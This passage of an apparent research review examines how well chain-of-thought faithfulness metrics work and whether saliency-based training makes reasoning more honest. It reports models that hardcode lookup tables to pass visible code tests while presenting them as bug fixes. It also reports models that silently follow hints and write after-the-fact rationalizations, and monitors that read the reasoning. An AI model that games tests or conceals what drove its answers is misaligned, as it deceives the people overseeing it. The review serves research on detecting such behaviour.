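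Liu and colleagues also swapped in reasoning that supported a different action. Later in training, the models more often kept the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone, which fits the prompt's large gradient share. But the paper reports gradient shares as one value per model and task, so we can't tell whether the prompt's share rose as this behaviour became more common.

Training made the models' answers with and without reasoning agree more often on the agent tasks, but not on maths and science questions with short prompts. A long prompt may therefore lead a model to rely on it more, and dividing every total by its number of tokens could hide this real effect. This division would also penalize padding too heavily. If a trace with 400 tokens at 0.5 gains 800 filler tokens at 0.05, its average norm falls from 0.5 to 0.2 although the useful part hasn't changed. Comparing traces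 of similar length, as Höth and colleagues did for AtManRL, avoids both problems.

### Four changes to the training update

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models rely more on their reasoning. They used a form of reinforcement learning similar to GRPO, left the responses, rewards and advantages unchanged, and modified only the update that follows, in one of four ways.

Update Mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the training program recomputes the response's probability. The model can then make the answer more likely only through the reasoning. The drawback is a mismatch with generation, when the answer tokens could attend to the prompt.

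Gradient Mask avoids the mismatch by leaving that computation unchanged. It blocks only the gradient that would pass through the attention links from answer to prompt, so training doesn't directly strengthen those links.

CoT Gradient selects positions instead of attention links. The network applies the same weights W at every token, and normally all tokens contribute to changing them. With X for the inputs to a layer and m equal to 1 at reasoning tokens and 0 elsewhere, the layer computes

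$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + (X \odot (1 - m))\,\text{sg}(W) + b,$$

where sg means that training treats the value as a constant. The output Y is the same as usual, but only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in W.

The fourth method, FACT, makes the prompt less dependable. It shifts each number in the model's representation h of the prompt by a small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss L, and trains on the result. For small ε,

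$$L(h + \delta) \approx L(h) + \varepsilon\, \lVert \nabla_h L \rVert_1.$$

The extra term penalizes the loss's sensitivity to the prompt. Grad-DE measures something very similar, although it uses the loss on the answer alone. A lower Grad-DE after FACT is therefore partly a direct result of the training, and is weaker evidence than the same change under the other methods.

Liu and colleagues tested a related idea by dropping the learning signal from the final action in a random 30% of training examples, so that those examples trained only the reasoning. Qwen3-4B's score on unfamiliar household tasks after reinforcement learning rose from 0.44 to 0.52. With this change, training also no longer made models favor the prompt's action more strongly when the reasoning conflicted with it. This supports the view that the usual update strengthens the direct path from prompt to answer, but it doesn't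 test whether the reasoning becomes more accurate.

### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The first training task was the arithmetic in which a Stanford professor's guess is right three times out of four. Under standard training, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to follow the guess increasingly often even when it was wrong, while its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made the number appear much more often in the reasoning. They also lowered Grad-DE, raised Grad-Nec and lowered the entropy. CoT Gradient produced the clearest change in the two gradient scores and was much more accurate than the other methods when the guess was wrong.

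However, Jia and colleagues count a guess as mentioned whenever its value appears in the reasoning. A model that ignored the professor and did every sum correctly would still "mention" the guess about 75% of the time, because the guess is the right answer that often. The higher rate could mean that the models disclosed the guess more often, or only that they wrote their answers in the reasoning.

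A second test is better evidence that the gradient scores track real influence. Jia and colleagues changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. They then compared how far each change moved the answer distribution:

$$\frac{|KL_{\text{CoT}}| - |KL_{\text{prompt}}|}{|KL_{\text{CoT}}| + |KL_{\text{prompt}}|}$$

If changing the reasoning moves the distribution by 0.9 and changing the prompt moves it by 0.3, the score is 0.5. Standard training made the score increasingly negative, while CoT Gradient, Gradient Mask and Update Mask kept it near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently. The gradient scores therefore agreed with a test that changes the actual text. However, both measure influence, not whether the reasoning describes its source.

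### Cheating on code tests

In the second task, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to fix a faulty program. The prompt showed the tests that decided the reward, so a model could pass by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. The paper's example prompt forbids this. The 4-billion-parameter models soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. None of the four methods stopped the cheating.

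How often the lookup table also appeared in the reasoning depended on the training method. It almost never did with standard training or Gradient Mask, but did much more often with CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT. Those three methods also had the lowest Grad-DE. A random ranking of the five methods would put these three lowest one time in ten, so this is better evidence than the ranking of two models. The larger models showed a similar pattern.

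The scores rank the three methods differently. Update Mask and FACT had the highest Grad-Nec, but CoT Gradient disclosed the lookup table most consistently. CoT Gradient also came first when a language model judged whether the reasoning revealed the cheating, with nearly complete disclosure, and it had the lowest entropy. Choosing a training method by Grad-Nec would have meant passing over the one with the best disclosure. Trace length could have contributed to the mismatch, but this is impossible to check without the lengths.

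The example traces suggest that the scores and disclosure improve together because the model drafts its answer in the chain of thought. With CoT Gradient, the model makes a generic remark about missing edge cases, writes "Here is a corrected version" and then drafts the entire lookup table, which the final answer repeats. The draft lowers the entropy because q can predict the answer from it. It probably raises Grad-Nec, because the model can copy the answer from it, and it counts as disclosure. But the model presents the table as a bug fix, and anyone who read the final code would have seen the table anyway.

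### Hints that were absent from training

The third task is harder to explain this way. Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary maths problems from DAPO-Math, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. They compared only standard training and CoT Gradient, because the two masking methods needed too much computation. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often.

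Among the answers that followed a hint, implicit mentions levelled off at about 90% with CoT Gradient but declined with standard training. Implicit mentions have the same weakness here as in the arithmetic task, because a model that follows a wrong hint gives the hinted number as its answer, so any trace that states the answer contains the hint's value. Explicit mentions are more informative. They became less common during standard training but stayed stable with CoT Gradient, so the method seems to have prevented a loss of disclosure. Grad-DE fell and Grad-Nec rose in the same model, which makes this the best evidence in the paper that the gradient scores can agree with a test of description.

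The gap in the gradient scores remained when Jia and colleagues looked only at answers that followed the hint, so it did not come entirely from the other answers. It could still have come from longer reasoning, since training can change length considerably. In *S-GRPO*, ordinary GRPO lengthened the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's GPQA traces from 6,034 to 7,354 tokens, but hardly changed those of Qwen3-8B.

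Even with length held constant, these results would not show that raising saliency makes reasoning more honest. Jia and colleagues changed the update without ever rewarding the gradient share, and the share and the disclosure both changed afterwards. Higher saliency might have caused the disclosure, or the new update might have caused both separately. Gradient Mask gives a reason not to assume the first explanation, because it increased both Grad-Nec and mentions of the guess in the arithmetic task, yet the model's reasoning almost never disclosed the lookup tables in the code task.

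## How are faithfulness metrics themselves checked?

Researchers cannot directly observe a model's true reasoning and grade a faithfulness metric against it. Jia and colleagues could therefore compare their gradient scores only with other tests of the reasoning, and that comparison is only as reliable as those tests. Every faithfulness metric needs evidence that it measures faithfulness rather than something that often accompanies it, such as confidence or length.

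Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which they can't observe directly. In psychology, a test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can give precise, repeatable numbers without being valid. Head circumference, for example, can be measured accurately but would be a poor test of intelligence. To check validity, researchers can try a test on cases with known answers, see whether it gives low scores where it should, and compare it with other tests of the same thing.

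### Changing what the model believes

One way to check a faithfulness metric is to test it on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such explanations by editing two copies of a model so that they give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy learns that Berlin is the capital of France and the other learns that London is, so both should answer "No" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy, but would be unfaithful if it named London instead.

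A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does, with ties counting half. For n pairs of a faithful explanation $u_i$ and an unfaithful one $v_i$, and a metric F,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(u_i) > F(v_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u_i) = F(v_i) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(u_i) < F(v_i) \end{cases}$$

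If a metric ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly and ties on 20, its diagnosticity is 0.70, counting each tie as half. Random scores would get 0.5. Both explanations in a pair are false and support the same answer, so a metric can't succeed by giving higher scores to explanations that are true or sound convincing.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks, which were checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, counting the objects in a category, and answering multi-step questions. The table shows the diagnosticity of five metrics for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

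| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler replacement | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Mistake injection | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

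Filler replacement was the only metric that beat 0.5 by a statistically significant margin in all eight cases. A simple simulation test, in which a smaller model predicted the answer with and without the explanation, scored about 0.50 throughout.

CC-SHAP is the only attribution-based metric in the comparison, so its results matter most for saliency. It performed poorly, averaging 0.55 overall and 0.52 without the analogies, where it scored 0.94 for one model and 0.32 for the other. Its results were poor even though the main experiments put the edited fact in the prompt instead of the weights, which should have suited CC-SHAP because an answer and a faithful explanation should both have drawn on that fact.

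The analogy results are also the least trustworthy. To check whether the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava measured how likely each explanation was under the edited model. The faithful explanation should be the more likely one, and it nearly always was on the fact questions. It was for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the real capitals were so strongly encoded in the models. Many of the "faithful" labels on that task may therefore be wrong. Editing Qwen's weights instead improved the results on the analogies but worked much less well on the fact questions.

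### Why filler replacement did well

Filler replacement favours whichever explanation makes the answer more probable, so its success supports saliency less than it seems to. The test measures the influence of the whole explanation by subtracting the answer's probability after the dots from its probability after the explanation. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.95 after the Berlin explanation, 0.80 after the London one and 0.70 after dots. The scores are 0.25 and 0.10. The probability after dots is nearly the same for both explanations, so it largely cancels out when the scores are compared.

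The test works here because an explanation that contradicts the model's beliefs influences its answer less. It would still miss an argument made up to support a professor's answer, because such an argument can be consistent with all of the model's beliefs. The result shows that influence can help identify explanations that conflict with a model's beliefs, which is only one kind of unfaithfulness.

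Most of the success also depends on using probabilities. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the score for filler replacement fell from 0.83 to 0.50 for Qwen on the fact questions. The answer probably stayed the same for most explanations, faithful or not, so their scores were tied.

The method has other limits. Most of the explanations came from templates or GPT-4o, not from the edited model. Explanations that Qwen wrote itself gave somewhat lower diagnosticity on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method also requires a metric that can score each example separately, using an explanation the model did not write. That seems to rule out hint verbalization, which depends on what the model itself writes when it sees the hint.

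### Tasks that reveal the computation

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate computations must have taken place. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built 13 such tasks in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*.

For example, a prompt could contain a table that assigns a random word to each number from 1 to 1,000, and ask for the word assigned to the sum of two numbers. If the model answers with the word for 612, it almost certainly computed 612. A trace that gives the sum as 621 is then wrong about what the model did, however convincing it looks, while a trace that gives 612 has the right value even if the model would have found the word without writing anything. Labeling traces this way is very useful for testing saliency because it doesn't assume that faithful text must influence the answer.

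Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a benchmark called BonaFide, using an automated process to label the faithfulness of 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models, both as a whole and step by step. They evaluated the metrics by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain of thought gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Here too, 0.5 is chance.

Most of the metrics performed close to chance. The best metric on whole traces scored 0.70, and a different one was best on single steps, at 0.59. Neither did well in the other setting, and both needed a lot of computation. Many metrics were also strongly biased towards one verdict. Results were worse on longer chains of thought, so the metrics may do poorly on current reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens.

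Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise earlier benchmarks for using plausibility or importance as a substitute for faithfulness. Saliency essentially measures this kind of importance, so if a benchmark labels a step faithful because the answer depends on it, a saliency score will do well on that benchmark by definition.

BonaFide is limited because few real tasks reveal their intermediate steps so clearly. Knowing that a model computed 612 also doesn't establish why it trusted a professor or chose one candidate over another. Still, BonaFide is the best available check on whether a metric detects false statements about a model's computation. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts a public leaderboard for it, so researchers could score saliency methods on the same traces.

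### Asking people to label traces

For ordinary questions, faithfulness metrics are usually checked against human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two experts label traces from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. The experts worked separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), partly because of the discussions and the discarded cases.

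Agreement between these labels and the automatic tests was much lower. The table gives averages and ranges over 16 combinations of model and question set for the corruption tests, and over eight for answer tracing, which needs the model's probabilities.

| Test | Average kappa | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake injection | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.36 |
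| Removing steps | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Early answering | 0.06 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| Answer tracing | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The single values are noisy, because each combination has at most about 100 traces. Random guessing scored anywhere from −0.21 to 0.07. The averages are more reliable, and none of them is good. (Paraphrasing here is not quite Lanham and colleagues' test, because the rewording may distort the meaning and an unchanged answer counts against the trace.)

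Answer tracing, which checks whether the answer becomes more probable as the reasoning goes on, performed worst in the benchmark. Of the metrics tested, it is the most similar to CIR, the score that Yu and colleagues used as a reward.

A crude rule that calls a trace unfaithful if its answer is wrong and faithful otherwise does better than all of these tests. Among the 1,183 traces that Shen and colleagues count, the experts called 23% of those with correct answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. The rule would match 68% of the experts' labels and give a kappa of 0.29 over the whole set. A metric should at least beat this rule before researchers claim that it detects unfaithfulness on this benchmark.

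The labels may account for some of the tests' poor results, because they are based on signs in the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning is unobservable. Skipped steps were the most common sign, making up 24% of those the experts recorded. A trace that skips a step may omit part of the computation, or it may accurately show that the model reached its conclusion without that step.

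One of their published examples shows how uncertain these judgements can be. A model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It explained that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because, they said, it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the steps seem consistent, and even if they weren't, an inconsistent trace can be an accurate record of inconsistent reasoning.

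Wang and colleagues, who studied internal features, doubt human judgements much as Jacovi and Goldberg do, because people can't see inside the model. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, a language model acting as a judge agreed with the experts better than any other method did, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions. But the judge read the same text as the experts and had very similar instructions, so it should agree with them whether or not their labels are right.

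### When influential reasoning looks less faithful

Some influence scores do worse than chance against human labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined soft faithfulness, which measures how strongly the answer depends on the reasoning by perturbing that reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.349 (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), so unfaithful traces usually scored higher than faithful ones.

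The reversal came from traces with correct answers. Those with reasoning the annotators considered faithful had the lowest average score, 0.23, while those that justified the answer after the fact had the highest, 0.41. Among traces with wrong answers, the score identified faithful reasoning no better or worse than guessing.

The paper suggests that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when some steps are missing. A model that has written a rationalization for a particular answer is less able to do this, so removing parts of the text affects its answer more. This fits the earlier examples of accurate text with little influence. If this explanation is right, choosing the trace with the highest influence score would often mean choosing the rationalization.

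Annotators' mistakes about which traces were rationalizations may explain some of the below-chance results, but probably not all. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* points out that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found below-chance results for related metrics, using labels that came from the tasks rather than from readers.

A model trained on such a score might still stop writing rationalizations as it learned to depend on its reasoning. But the results remove one reason to expect the training to work, the assumption that influential traces are usually more faithful even before training.

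### Does training on one metric raise the others?

If several metrics measure the same thing, training that raises one should raise the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a method called FaithMATE. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question, and one metric scores them all. Training then teaches the model either to imitate the highest-scoring one or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. Afterwards, the researchers measure every metric again. The transfer from metric i to metric j is

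$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(\text{after training on } f_i) - f_j(\text{before training}).$$

The experiments used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on science questions from OpenBookQA and logic questions from LogiQA. The six metrics were CC-SHAP, four corruption tests (early answering, mistake injection, paraphrasing and filler replacement) and a version of Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. The unlearning score was the share of reasoning steps whose removal from the model's weights changes the answer.

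| Training target | Metric measured | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| A corruption test | Another corruption test, on OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| A corruption test | Another corruption test, on LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| Unlearning | A corruption test or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| A corruption test or unlearning | CC-SHAP | 54 of 60 |

Gains usually carried over, but far from always. Five of the eight failures in the first row came from Gemma on the logic questions. The size of the gain also varied a lot. On OpenBookQA, training on filler replacement raised the unlearning score by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training directly on unlearning. Training on mistake injection raised it by only 0.010.

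Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more reliable target because its gains carry over more consistently, but the evidence is weaker than their figure of 47 out of 55 (85%) suggests. That figure excludes one training run, in which Llama imitated the highest-scoring traces on LogiQA and all four corruption scores fell. Including the run gives 48 out of 60 (80%), slightly below the 83% for transfer in the other direction, where they did not exclude it.

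### Shared gains can have a shared flaw

Agreement between metrics is evidence of validity only if they don't all share the same flaw. Four of the six metrics give a model a higher score when it changes its answer, or loses confidence in it, after something disturbs its reasoning or its knowledge. A model that became easier to disturb in general would score higher on all four, even if it didn't describe itself any more accurately.

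The unlearning test seems to be vulnerable to this. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added control tasks in which the model unlearned irrelevant knowledge or text with its words shuffled. Neither control should measure whether the original reasoning was faithful, but both produced substantial scores. The controls also helped explain why scores vary so much with model size and chain-of-thought length. The test therefore partly measures the damage that unlearning does to the model, regardless of which text it unlearns. A gain of 0.04 after training could mean that the model relies more on the knowledge it writes down, or that it has become easier to damage.

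Sun and colleagues measure every gain against the model before training, so the gains may have other explanations. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every run, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. A model that is more confident in its answers can lose more confidence when its reasoning is corrupted, and this alone can raise its corruption scores. A model trained on randomly chosen traces would be a better baseline. Length is less of a concern than with AtManRL because the chains of thought stayed about as long as before.

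The paraphrasing results also suggest that some of the training just makes models more sensitive to changes in the chain of thought. Paraphrasing is the only corruption test that scores higher when the answer stays the same. When Sun and colleagues trained models on mistake injection, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA.

The pattern was clearer when Sun and colleagues combined trained models. For Llama on OpenBookQA, they added together the weight changes from pairs of models, each trained on a different corruption test. Combining the early-answering and filler-replacement models raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, while training on either target alone had raised its own score by less than 0.03. Both of these tests reward sensitivity. But all six combinations did worse than the original model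 on paraphrasing, the one test that penalizes sensitivity.

This matters for saliency training, which also rewards answers that depend on the text. AtManRL's gain on mistake injection makes gains on early answering and filler replacement more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and results on paraphrasing might well get worse.

### The direction nobody tested

CC-SHAP rose in 54 of 60 cases, stayed the same in three and fell in three. This is the most consistent result in the study, and it is encouraging for attribution because CC-SHAP works so differently from the corruption tests. The gains were small, though. They averaged about 0.02 on OpenBookQA and 0.01 on LogiQA, on a scale from −1 to 1. (The second average leaves out a printed gain that would put Gemma's score above the maximum of 1.)

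The starting scores are more surprising than the gains, because they ranged from 0.64 to 0.98, whereas Parcalabescu and Frank found that most CC-SHAP scores were between −0.2 and 0.2. The models and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that details of the calculation strongly affect the scores. CC-SHAP scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

In FaithMATE, Sun and colleagues never used CC-SHAP as a training target. They say it takes too long, at about five minutes per example, although the unlearning test, which they did train on, takes about 20. They mention AtManRL's saliency reward as related work but did not test it. FaithMATE therefore shows that training on corruption tests or unlearning tends to raise an attribution score. It doesn't show that training on an attribution score raises other faithfulness scores, which is what saliency training depends on.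 Admoni and colleagues did train on attribution scores, but two attribution methods seldom agreed on which explanation was best.

FaithMATE also leaves out hint verbalization because the results depend heavily on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. As a result, none of its six metrics checks whether the text states what caused the answer. Sun and colleagues say they measure how far the metrics agree under training and do not claim to verify that any of them is valid.

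## What experiment would test saliency as a proxy?

To find out whether a saliency reward makes reasoning more faithful, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them on tests that none of the rewards used. AtManRL's revised version already compares training with a saliency reward to training with length penalties, but it uses only hints to test whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

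### The training arms

Every arm should start from the same model and get the same questions and number of updates, so that only the reward differs.

One arm uses the outcome reward alone. The untrained model is not a good enough baseline, because ordinary training can change faithfulness too. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own correct solutions raised its unfaithfulness score on maths problems from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding objectives for faithfulness and efficiency gave 18.3%, which is better than ordinary training but no better than leaving the model alone. (Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points.)

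A second group of arms adds length penalties, because saliency training shortens the reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three kinds. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. L1 gives the model a target length and penalizes any deviation from it. The group length penalty (GLP) compares each response with the others to the same question. If a response has length $n_i$, and the shortest and longest have lengths $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$, a correct response gets a bonus proportional to

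$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}.$$

For correct responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, respectively. Wrong responses can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short.

The experiment needs at least two kinds of penalty, each at several strengths, because length alone doesn't determine the effect. For Qwen3-8B, GLP shortened the reasoning by 65%, to around 350 tokens, and made it slightly more useful for predicting the model's other answers. L1 made it less useful at targets of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, but not at 512. A curve drawn from one kind of penalty could make a saliency reward look better or worse than it is.

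Earlier results on length penalties also conflict. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that length penalties make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing length above a threshold. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect. Kaufmann and colleagues ask more broadly when developers can safely optimize the chain of thought, and saliency training is an untested case.

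The third kind of arm adds the saliency reward, preferably at three strengths, to test whether a stronger reward has a larger effect. Researchers who use AtManRL's reward should first check its direction, since the printed formula appears to be reversed, and then check how strongly the mask suppresses the reasoning. In an implementation note, Höth and colleagues mention multiplying the mask values by 10 before adding them to the attention scores. If this applies to the starting value of −0.4, each token's attention weight initially falls to about 2% of its normal size before rescaling, compared with 67% without the multiplication.

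In the fourth arm, each trace gets the saliency score of another trace for the same question. The rewards then have the same spread as in the saliency arm but no longer depend on the trace's own content. If this arm improves as much as the saliency arm, the improvement comes from something other than saliency, such as the extra randomness in the reward. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Did the Model Use That?*, where they trained models to state whether outside information had changed their answers. With correct labels, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, but with shuffled labels it stayed at chance.

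A useful variant would sort the traces by length and swap saliency scores only between neighbours. The swapped reward would then favour short traces about as much as the real saliency reward does, which no standard length penalty can guarantee.

The last arm rewards faithfulness directly, to find out how much improvement is possible. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) inserts a cue into a question and rewards the explanation for mentioning the cue when it changed the answer and for leaving it out when it didn't. The correlation between a cue's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation started near zero and, for randomly inserted words, rose to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for cues about a user's opinion, but it gives the same values for a different training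 method, so those figures may be a copying error.

This arm would need three precautions:

- Half the cues should change the answer and half should not. If most cues have no effect, the model can earn a high reward by never mentioning any.
- Researchers should keep remeasuring which cues have an effect. Cheah and colleagues measured this once, before training, so their labels could become outdated as the model changed.
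- The reward should apply to reasoning written before the answer. Theirs applied to explanations written afterwards.

Even then, the arm may not show the true upper limit. Training on random words transferred only weakly to opinions for Llama (a correlation of 0.18) and not at all for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of the same reward and their results stayed at chance, although they left out parts of the original setup.

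### Tasks where the route is known

Some training questions should contain a planted shortcut, such as the professor's guess that Jia and colleagues added to arithmetic problems. Researchers can then tell which answers depended on the guess by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. The guess should usually be right, because otherwise the model learns from the outcome reward to ignore it.

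Other training questions should have no hints. A model trained on the same hint thousands of times may learn a stock sentence about professors without learning to disclose influences in general. The final tests should therefore use kinds of hint that were not in any arm's training data, such as a tool's output or a user's political views. Zhou and colleagues found that training on user suggestions alone made models worse at reporting other influences, so testing only one kind of hint can miss a loss on another.

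The experiment also needs problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, such as those it gets right at least half the time with reasoning and less than 5% of the time without. The model already needs the text on these problems, so saliency training has little to add, and a fall in accuracy would suggest that the training has removed useful reasoning. Saliency training can have more effect on easy problems. Researchers should measure accuracy with and without reasoning again after training, because the model may have become worse at answering directly.

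### What to measure

Researchers should first check that saliency really rose, using an attribution method that works differently from the one in the reward. AtManRL's mask changes attention, so removing one whole sentence at a time would be a reasonable choice. If the mask score rises but the removal score does not, the model has probably learned to exploit the mask, and the experiment hasn't tested saliency in general.

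The next test is whether the chain of thought describes the hint's influence. The simplest measure is the verbalization rate among answers that the hint changed, reported with the share of all prompts on which the model silently follows the hint. The second figure is needed because training can change how often models follow hints at all. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, GLP raised the effect of one misleading medical cue on Olmo3-7B from 25 to 39 percentage points.

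Their main measure of disclosure, called g-mean², corrects for answers that match the hint by chance. It estimates the share R of hinted answers that the hint caused:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{no hint})}{P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{hint})}$$

Suppose the hinted answer appears 40% of the time with the hint and 15% without it, so R is 0.625. If a monitor reading the reasoning flags half of the hinted answers, its adjusted detection rate is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The score, g-mean², multiplies this by the geometric mean of the rates at which the monitor correctly clears responses to prompts without a hint and responses that resisted the hint. If those rates are 0.95 and 0.90, g-mean² is 0.74. The adjustment assumes that the flagged answers are the ones the hint caused, which may be wrong for individual traces.

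The monitor should also distinguish a hint given as the reason for an answer from a hint given as confirmation. After L1 training with the shortest target, the share of Qwen3-4B's hinted answers that presented the hint as agreeing with a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

Hints cover only one kind of statement, so the description test should include tasks like those in BonaFide, where the answer reveals an intermediate result.

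The third measure is prediction, using counterfactual simulation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues score it by the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), where a is the share of correct predictions with or without the reasoning:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}.$$

For the original Olmo3-7B, the reasoning raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible improvement.

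NSG can fall even if the reasoning is as accurate as before, because nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. L1 training made Olmo3-7B's answers less consistent on one diabetes task. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model gave its most common answer 84% of the time, down from 99%, and NSG fell from 77% to 12%. The reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer reliably followed it.

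Saliency training could also make a model's answers less consistent, because a model that depends more on its text may change its answer more often as the text varies between samples. Researchers should therefore sample each answer about ten times and compare NSG with the highest value that the model's consistency allows. For Qwen3-4B, GLP lowered NSG from 32.7% to 23.0%, but the maximum also fell, from 64.0% to 49.2%. The reasoning still provided 47% of the possible gain, compared with 51% before.

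Both tests are necessary because they can give different results. NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, while disclosure of a user's views never fell by more than 0.08 on the g-mean² scale.

For the last measure, researchers should examine the model's internals. On factual questions, they can use unlearning if they subtract the effect of unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text.

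The researchers should not use any of these tests to choose which version of a model to keep. They can choose by accuracy on separate problems, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did. They should also measure how often models correct their own mistakes, since Höth and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage self-correction.

### Does the effect run through saliency?

Saliency and disclosure may both rise without one causing the other. Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A trial might measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take years. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate strictly, requiring that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

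Researchers usually check this with four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies to a treatment for multiple sclerosis. For saliency training, they would be:

1. Training improves faithfulness.
2. Training raises saliency.
3. Saliency and faithfulness are correlated.
4. Among traces with the same saliency, training makes no further difference to faithfulness.

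With Z for the training arm, S for saliency and T for whether a trace discloses the hint, the fourth condition is

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

The table uses invented numbers to show one case that meets the conditions and one that doesn't.

| Arm | Traces with high saliency | Disclosure at high saliency | Disclosure at low saliency | Overall disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
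| Saliency reward, case A | 53% | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Saliency reward, case B | 80% | 40% | 20% | 36% |

In case A, disclosure rises only because more traces have high saliency. In case B, training raises saliency and high-saliency traces still disclose more than others, but overall disclosure falls. Statisticians call case B the surrogate paradox, and a researcher who looked only at correlations within each arm would miss it.

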